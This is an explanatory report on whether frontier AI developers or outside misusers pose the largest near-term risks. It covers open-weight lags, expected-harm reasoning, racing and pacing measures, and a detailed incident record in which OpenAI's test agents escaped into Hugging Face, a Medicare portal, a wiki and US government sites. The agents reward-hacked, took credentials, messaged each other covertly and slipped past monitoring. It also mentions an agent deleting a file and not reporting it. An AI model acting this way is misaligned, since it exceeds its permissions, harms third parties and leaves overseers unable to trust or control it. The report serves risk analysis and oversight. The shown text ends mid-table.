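# Whether the largest near-term AI risks come from the companies and governments building frontier models

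## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Researchers who study AI risks disagree about where the worst harm between now and about 2030 is likely to start. Some worry most about the few companies and governments that build the most capable systems. A builder could lose control of its own AI, cut corners in a race with rivals, or use the technology to take power. Others worry more about the criminals, terrorists, hostile agencies and careless users who get hold of capable AI as it spreads.

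Whether the claim is true matters because the remedies for misuse and for concentrated power conflict. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, places them on an axis from control to distribution. People who fear misuse tend to want control, such as limits on who may use or publish the best models, while people who fear concentrated power tend to want wide access and more openness about what laboratories and governments do with AI. Barak, who works at both OpenAI and Harvard, thinks neither extreme would end well.

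### Who builds the models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, so a model stops counting as frontier as better ones arrive. No fixed size or amount of computing power marks the boundary. Many frontier models now work as agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

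Three American companies lead the field in late 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first with 169 points, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. These models are closed, which means outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for abuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Developers also use their own models inside the company, often before release. Outsiders mostly know only what the developer chooses to tell them about this internal deployment.

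Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Of the five open-weight developers Lambert gives as examples, four are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai) and one, Meta, is American. Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with a model called Ergo. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places on another widely used index on 1 September, and open-weight models held the next four.

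The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody monitors them.

Governments have several roles. They test models, as AISI does in Britain and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does in the United States. They also decide whether to regulate them. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Governments buy models too, and Barak expects heavy pressure on developers to supply classified users with models that refuse fewer requests. Occasionally, governments build their own. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it, though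 all the leaders in Mantell and Stewart's October ranking belong to companies.

### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between closed and open-weight models matters to the dispute because it determines how long an ability stays with its builders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight release's score on a common scale and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is wider.

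Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives lags ranging from about three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026, with seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that September. For hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored as well in October as the best closed models had in spring. AISI had earlier measured a cyber lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, but warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber at its release, but still well short of the best closed American models.

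The estimated lag also depends on the test. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. Estimates therefore range from roughly three to ten months.

Even ten months is short compared with a period that runs to 2030. If companies keep publishing weights at this pace, anyone with suitable hardware will have most of the capabilities that only the builders' models have today well before then. But downloading a model does not give someone the builders' computing power, their unreleased models, or the ability to change a system that millions of other people depend on.

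### What "come from" could mean

Suppose a gang downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital. Whether that danger came from the company that built the model depends on whether we are asking whose system caused the harm, whose decision could have prevented it, or who deliberately used the system to cause harm. Four invented cases show how the answers to these questions can differ.

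| Invented case | Whose system did the harm? | Whose decision, besides the user's, could have prevented it? | Who wielded it on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in internal deployment escapes a test and wrecks another firm's servers | The developer's | The developer's | Nobody |
| A fraudster uses a closed model to empty bank accounts | The developer's | The developer's, at any moment | The fraudster |
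| A gang uses an altered open-weight model to shut down a hospital | The gang's own copy | The developer's, until release | The gang |
| A president uses AI in place of officials who would have refused to help cancel an election | The developer's, or a copy the state runs | The developer's, or a court's | The president |

The runaway agent is an example of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators fail to prevent or stop them. The fraudster and the gang are examples of diffuse misuse, the harmful use of AI by many separate people or groups other than the developers. The president's scheme is an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI replaces the human helpers once needed. Such a coup is the most extreme form of power concentration, in which a very small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions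 used to share.

If a risk is said to come from whoever could have prevented it, the claim that danger comes from the builders is nearly true by definition, because a developer can almost always decline to train or release a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, distinguishes who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. Judging the last of these requires an estimate of marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A company that withholds its model's weights prevents very little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable model. The first company able to publish weights at that level could prevent more by withholding them, since, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a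 release reaches every kind of actor at once, with no way to exclude some of them.

If the claim counts only intended harm, it still covers coups and abuse by states but excludes accidents and reckless haste, which are much of what worries people about the builders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists organisational failure and competitive deployment, neither of which requires anyone to intend harm, as starting causes of catastrophe separate from misaligned AI and harmful human use.

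The usual categories of AI risk do not settle the claim, because they do not separate the builders of frontier models from outsiders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and systemic effects. Its misuse category includes corporations and nation states as well as lone criminals. A chief executive who turned a model against the public would count as a misuser, so ranking misuse first in a survey does not mean ranking outsiders first.

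The version of the claim most worth testing is between these extremes. It compares harm from systems that builders run or direct themselves, whether through accident, haste or intent, with harm that outsiders do using models they have rented or downloaded. Decisions to release weights fall into both categories, and much of the policy debate is about them.

### What "largest" could mean

Harm recorded so far is the easiest measure to check. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. By that definition, they find that the most pressing concerns today are misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

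Expected harm weights each possible loss by its probability. This is the standard approach in risk management; Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000, which advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact. Judging risks by their worst plausible outcome ignores probability once a scenario is credible enough to consider. This approach is most appealing when the loss would be permanent. Grey and Segerie note that some researchers would prioritize preventing unlikely but irreversible disasters because nobody could learn from the mistake.

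An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Danger A has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a 10 trillion dollar loss, while danger B costs 8 billion dollars every year.

| | Danger A | Danger B | Danger A at half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss in a given year | 0.1% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Most likely record after ten years | Nothing | $80 billion | Nothing |
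| Expected loss per year | $10 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| Worst single year | $10 trillion | $8 billion | $10 trillion |

B has far larger recorded losses, and A has a 99% chance of causing none in ten years. But A has the larger expected loss, because a 0.1% yearly chance of losing 10 trillion dollars works out to 10 billion dollars a year, compared with 8 billion for B. If A's probability were half as high, its expected loss would be 5 billion and B's would be larger. The ranking changes at a yearly chance of 0.08%, and the evidence is too weak to distinguish 0.08% from 0.1% for an event that has never happened.

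Waiting for more data hardly helps. Ten quiet years have a probability of 99.0% if A's yearly chance is 0.1%, and 99.5% if it is 0.05%, so a quiet decade barely favours the lower figure. Someone who began by considering the two figures equally likely would need about 1,400 quiet years to consider the lower one twice as likely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the world has not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this does not prove they are safe. A quiet record does not prove that the builders are safe either. Unlike A's yearly chance, real probabilities also change as models improve, which makes an old record even less informative.

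Two people who agree on every probability can also rank the dangers differently if they weigh the losses differently. Some losses, such as a stolen election, are hard to measure in dollars. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate severity on a five-point scale whose top level grouped together more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, and global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. They concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. If so, a danger of seized power would count for a hundred times as much as before, even if nobody changed their estimate of its likelihood. The meaning of "catastrophic" varies too. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people.

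### What evidence can do

Even if nobody can observe A's probability directly, researchers can test the steps that lead to A. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend breaking each route to disaster into steps and requiring separate evidence for each one. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that A requires an AI system to attempt sabotage in a given year (10%), its developer to miss the attempt (10% of those cases), and the damage then to spread beyond repair (10% again). These multiply to the original 0.1%. If an experiment then showed that developers miss half of such attempts, A's probability would rise to 0.5% and its expected loss to 50 billion dollars a year, six times B's. But the experiment would have tested only one step. If the damage turned out to spread beyond repair in only 1% of cases, A's expected loss would fall to 5 billion dollars, below B's. In much of the real dispute, one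 side points to a step where experiments or incidents have shown safeguards to be weak, and the other points to a step that nobody has tested.

Forecasts rely on judgment where evidence is missing. In a study by Saeri and colleagues, an expert panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for most of the risks it considered. The researchers say these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies, but gives no probabilities. It recommends building resilience while the uncertainty lasts.

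The two views of where danger starts also imply different timing, which can be checked against incident records. If builders are the main source, warning signs should appear first inside their own organizations, during internal deployment and pre-release testing, and should worsen as the newest models improve. If outsiders with downloaded models are the main source, serious harm should rise some months after closed models gain a dangerous ability, when open-weight models catch up, and should exceed the harm the same people caused before. The test is imperfect because outsiders also misuse closed models and companies do not have to publish everything that goes wrong internally.

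## Why might the companies building frontier AI be the main danger?

The companies building frontier AI might be the main danger because their staff use new models before most outsiders can examine them. If a model is dangerous, things could first go badly wrong inside the company. Rivals are close behind, so a company that delays a release could lose its lead. Outsiders see little of what happens before release, so they can rarely tell whether the company waited long enough. This could end badly even if nobody intends harm, and a deliberate attempt to seize power would be a further danger.

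### What happens before release

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the top level in the company's own safety rules. By October a model of that name shared first place among public models. Until Astra's release, the public knew only what OpenAI chose to publish about its hacking ability.

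In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, described two ways in which internal deployment could end in disaster. In one, a company automates more and more of its AI research, and a misaligned system uses its role in that research to shape its successors or escape control. In the other, the same automation gives one company a large, hidden lead, which it turns into economic and political power. They also warned that governance concentrates on publicly released products, so much of it may not cover a model that stays inside the company.

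Developers run some internal tests with safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about whether a model can break into a network if it refuses to try. Without the usual refusals, these versions are more likely to comply with harmful requests than any model customers can use.

AI companies also use internal models for much of their own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers. Research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a range from routine help, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their own successors without human involvement. He thinks AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to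 soon. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to contribute to a burst of better training methods as early as 2027. An agent that works on training code can come much closer to the weights, the computing clusters and the design of the next model than a customer's agent does.

Outsiders see little of the data that AI companies hold on their own models. In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly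 seven times as fast. Such a change becomes clear only after several more models, so OpenAI could not have been sure of it in February. Still, outsiders first saw the data some nine months after the change, and the test text came from OpenAI's private code, which makes the result hard for anyone else to reproduce. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own curve and remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

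Developers' early access to a model can also reduce risk, because they can find and fix a dangerous flaw before release. People who consider developers the main danger therefore have to explain why developers will use this time badly, and the reason they give is competition.

### Why careful companies might still hurry

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) treats the race between AI companies as a collective action problem, in which all of them would be better off if they cooperated on safety, but each believes it gains by defecting.

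In a hypothetical case, two evenly matched companies, each worth $1 trillion, compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each must decide whether to skip two months of safety testing. If one skips while its rival tests, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, a gain worth $50 billion. Skipping also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, so the expected cost to the world is $100 billion. But the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, which leaves it an expected net gain of $40 billion from skipping.

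The calculation gives the same result if the rival has already skipped testing, because a company that tests would then be certain to lose. So both companies skip, and neither gains an edge. The chance of disaster rises by two percentage points, and each company ends up 20 billion dollars worse off than if both had tested.

An agreement could solve the problem. Felstead suggests joint testing, shared accident reports, and a promise to stop if a model crosses a set danger threshold. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may face an antitrust case, and Felstead argues that this possibility can deter them even when the legal risk is small.

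Real companies have more reasons to be careful than the invented ones. Customers and recruits may demand safety. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. His best public example is Anthropic's commitment to give an outside evaluator access similar to an employee's. Anthropic made this commitment on its own, and the White House later encouraged similar steps across the industry.

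The hiring story is an anecdote from an interested party. Even if it is accurate, the strategy has a drawback that Amodei concedes. It works best for the company in front, and staying in front speeds up the whole field. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade. Rivals copy the speed as well as the safety practices, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that any company can restrain itself against its own interests, and notes that Amodei did not postpone Anthropic's stock market listing despite his worries.

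Amodei himself accepts part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a commercially driven race to the bottom could make the risks more acute, and that developers should slow down to give prevention time to keep up.

### What a six-week delay bought

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

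The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's postponement of a training run delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate depends heavily on Anthropic having postponed the run without stopping its research. Staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and look for better training methods, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

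Postponing a model by 42 days can delay Anthropic's research by only two or three days. Suppose, using an invented number, that the postponed model would make research 6% faster than the current model does. Going without it for 42 days then loses 6% of 42 days' research, or about two and a half days. The group's simulation is more complicated, but there too a late model delays further progress only by as much as it would have helped.

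Companies can also make large capability gains without a better pretrained model. Lorica compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that better methods accumulate unused while a limit on pretraining lasts. A company that resumes pretraining afterwards can catch up quickly, and the methods could be stolen or leaked in the meantime.

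Anthropic also announced a measure that might slow progress more. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such waits in the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland published separate estimates.

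| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new frontier model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in Lifland's case) | The same two milestones about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

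A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model, so the lost time accumulates. These forecasts are uncertain. Both sets come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. If AI speeds up research less than the group assumes, all the numbers would change.

The delay could still have been useful even if it was worth only the estimated two to three days. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment, and a model that is harder to steal and better behaved is safer even if it arrives on almost the same day. If the estimate is right, the delay also set Anthropic back less than it appears, because its product reaches the market six weeks late but the company loses little of its position in research.

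If Anthropic had instead stopped all its research, it could have delayed the world's first dangerous model by no more than its lead over the next company, unless the others slowed down too. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied among public models in October, so by that measure the lead was zero. According to Downes's (2026) commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic has similarly argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. Restraint by one company can make its own models safer, but it can do little to slow the field.

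### Are the developers still the safest holders?

Someone will control these models, and it is hard to name anyone who would safeguard them better than the leading developers. They have the largest safety teams, can monitor how customers use a model, and can withdraw it, whereas a gang with a downloaded copy offers none of these protections.

Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But the number of staff does not show whether they have solved the problem or can stop a launch. Anthropic has made safety central to its identity, yet Amodei said it delayed its next model because the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had.

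Monitoring works better on customers than on a company's own agents, which are harder to supervise because they work on internal systems, often with wider permissions. OpenAI's plan in August included better security for its research environments and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning, which suggests that it saw gaps in both. Monitoring also stops working if someone steals a model's weights, because the thief can run a copy as privately as anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Developers worry about this too, and weight security was one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's delay.

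Developers do hold models back. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so its safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

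Pausing a model's release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't limit internal deployment. If research continues during the pause, the company and those it gives access to will be the only users of its best model for longer. Anthropic's 14-day wait slightly offsets this. Withdrawing a model helps only after somebody notices a problem, and it can't undo what an agent has already done on other people's computers.

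The company usually makes these decisions itself. Amodei has compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report problems but cannot impose fines.

A given model is usually safer with its developer than with a random outsider. But developers run the most capable models in very large numbers, with more computing power than almost anyone else, so they could be the largest source of total risk even if they are also the most careful. Similarly, a large airline may be the safest operator of big aircraft and still be the one whose crash would kill the most people.

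### How badly aligned would the models have to be?

Much of the argument about accidents depends on misalignment. If models reliably did what their developers intended, internal deployment would cause few accidental disasters. But a reliable model would also carry out an insider's harmful orders, and theft would still be a danger.

Accidents matter even if the models aren't plotting anything, because companies use them on such a large scale. If a company's agents perform a million tasks a day and do something seriously harmful in one task per million, that is one harmful act a day. A monitor that catches 99% of these acts would miss one about every hundred days. If they are ordinary mistakes, the company can probably repair most of the damage and learn from them.

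A model that misbehaves only when it expects not to be monitored could evade a monitor that catches 99% of ordinary mistakes, because that rate was measured on mistakes nobody was trying to hide. People who expect this kind of misalignment worry far more about internal deployment than people who expect ordinary mistakes, even when they agree about everything else.

AI models can also become more dangerous without becoming less aligned, because more capable models can do more damage when they misbehave. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Amodei warned in September that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

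Amodei nevertheless believes that careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but does not expect good engineering and moderate caution to be enough for superintelligence. Lifland thinks developers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, and that making the risk very low would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei, in his September essay, put the useful amount of extra time at a year or two. Even a year or two is far more than any measure in the table would provide.

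## What harm have developers' own systems caused so far?

In 2026 OpenAI's agents entered computer systems belonging to Hugging Face, the Australian agency that runs Medicare, and several others. The agents exceeded the limits OpenAI intended, without any human directing them to. The damage reported so far is far from catastrophic, consisting mostly of exposed credentials and copied files. But the activity went on for weeks before OpenAI understood it, and in two cases outsiders noticed it first.

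| Where the agents acted | When | Reported damage | Who noticed first | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki | From 24 May | About 17,000 unwanted posts | A moderator of the wiki | 4 September |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An agent read non-public files; no sign that it reached patient records | OpenAI, in a later review | 23 September |
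| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 servers and took credentials and private code | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Websites of the SEC and the Commerce Department's Census Bureau | Summer | Agents read public information; no sign of a break-in | OpenAI, in a later review | 25 September |

### Hugging Face

The most serious incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Some agents got stuck on their tasks and broke into other companies' servers to look for the answers. The main model involved in the break-ins was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

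About 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts 17,613 separate actions listed in Hugging Face's report. The campaign began on 9 July and lasted about four and a half days. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of those days, until the company cut off their access on 13 July.

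The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

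The incident also affected other organisations. According to OpenAI (2026), its agents used four accounts on four outside services, two of them only to read data. The agents also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. Modal told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that its own platform was unharmed and that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet.

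OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own internal systems. They read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says the agents did not affect customer data or its products.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It also told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

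OpenAI first said that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI's alarm came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, so most of the delay came from not noticing the activity.

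The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most of them already had the answers that OpenAI's grading program required, but wrongly concluded from a public description of the test that they needed more. The tasks also contributed to the problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat.

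Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. This was a loss of control rather than misuse, as defined earlier.

### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI had chances to stop the agents earlier. Its timeline starts on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not understand how much this behaviour mattered.

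On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired it, closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. The company began stopping the runs on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

OpenAI replies that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response, but that this is clear only with hindsight. This is fair for any single warning, because a company running huge numbers of agents will see many odd events that turn out to be harmless. It is less convincing for the whole series, which included a sighting by staff, an automated alert and an outage within about six weeks.

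Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing details. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cloud systems.

While OpenAI was missing these signs, its agents were also filling DSEWiki with messages. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them, according to a timeline by the programmer Willison. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week. The public learned of this only on 4 September, when independent researchers published a report.

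OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the company had classed the wiki posts as misaligned behaviour rather than a security incident. That classification makes sense for a security team, because the agents did far less harm to the wiki than to Hugging Face. But the posts were an early warning for anyone trying to judge the risk, because they began almost seven weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

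Further searches found more than ten other websites that the agents had used to exchange messages. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) notes that this activity was not hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. This may make monitoring harder. US senator Blumenthal (2026) complained about the change, among other things, in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

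### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

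| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
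| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, speaks about it publicly | 96 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs, which helps explain the first 54 days of the delay. The 29 days it then took to tell the agency are harder to explain. OpenAI's email went to an address for tips from the public, and the government added to the delay by taking nine more days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

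The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

It is also uncertain whether this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to an entrance that required no password. The agent may simply have followed those directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense.

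An open entrance could explain how the agent got in, but it does not fully explain OpenAI's email, because creating a test file on a government server goes beyond reading what a website offers. The agent's activity logs would probably settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when The Record published its article.

### American government websites

OpenAI announced on 25 September that its agents had also visited American government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, list two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data. The agents read public information. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC passwords, opened accounts, changed data or broken into anything.

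*OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) dates the visits to the summer and describes the access as unauthorised, though the agencies said it exposed no private data. Because the exact dates are missing, the delay in disclosure could be anything from days to nearly four months.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a Department of Education site and failed. The department found no effect on its website or databases. The attempt matters less for its damage than as a sign of how little OpenAI knew about where its agents were going. Transluce had been tracing the agents through data on the open web, and passed some of what it found to OpenAI. It also found suspicious activity on other federal and state sites, but could not clearly attribute all of it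 to OpenAI.

OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed was routine research, in which agents looked up public information to answer questions. That may well be right, but the Medicare incident also began as routine research.

### How much developers differ

OpenAI has the longest list of known incidents, but Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during tests before release. OpenAI also reviewed billions of runs and had several groups of outside researchers following its agents. A developer that searched less would have fewer incidents to report, so a longer list doesn't prove that a company is more careless.

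Tests that give every model the same tasks allow a fairer comparison. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One of them measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score instead of doing the task properly. The same kind of behaviour led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments, in which Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, meets the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

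| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
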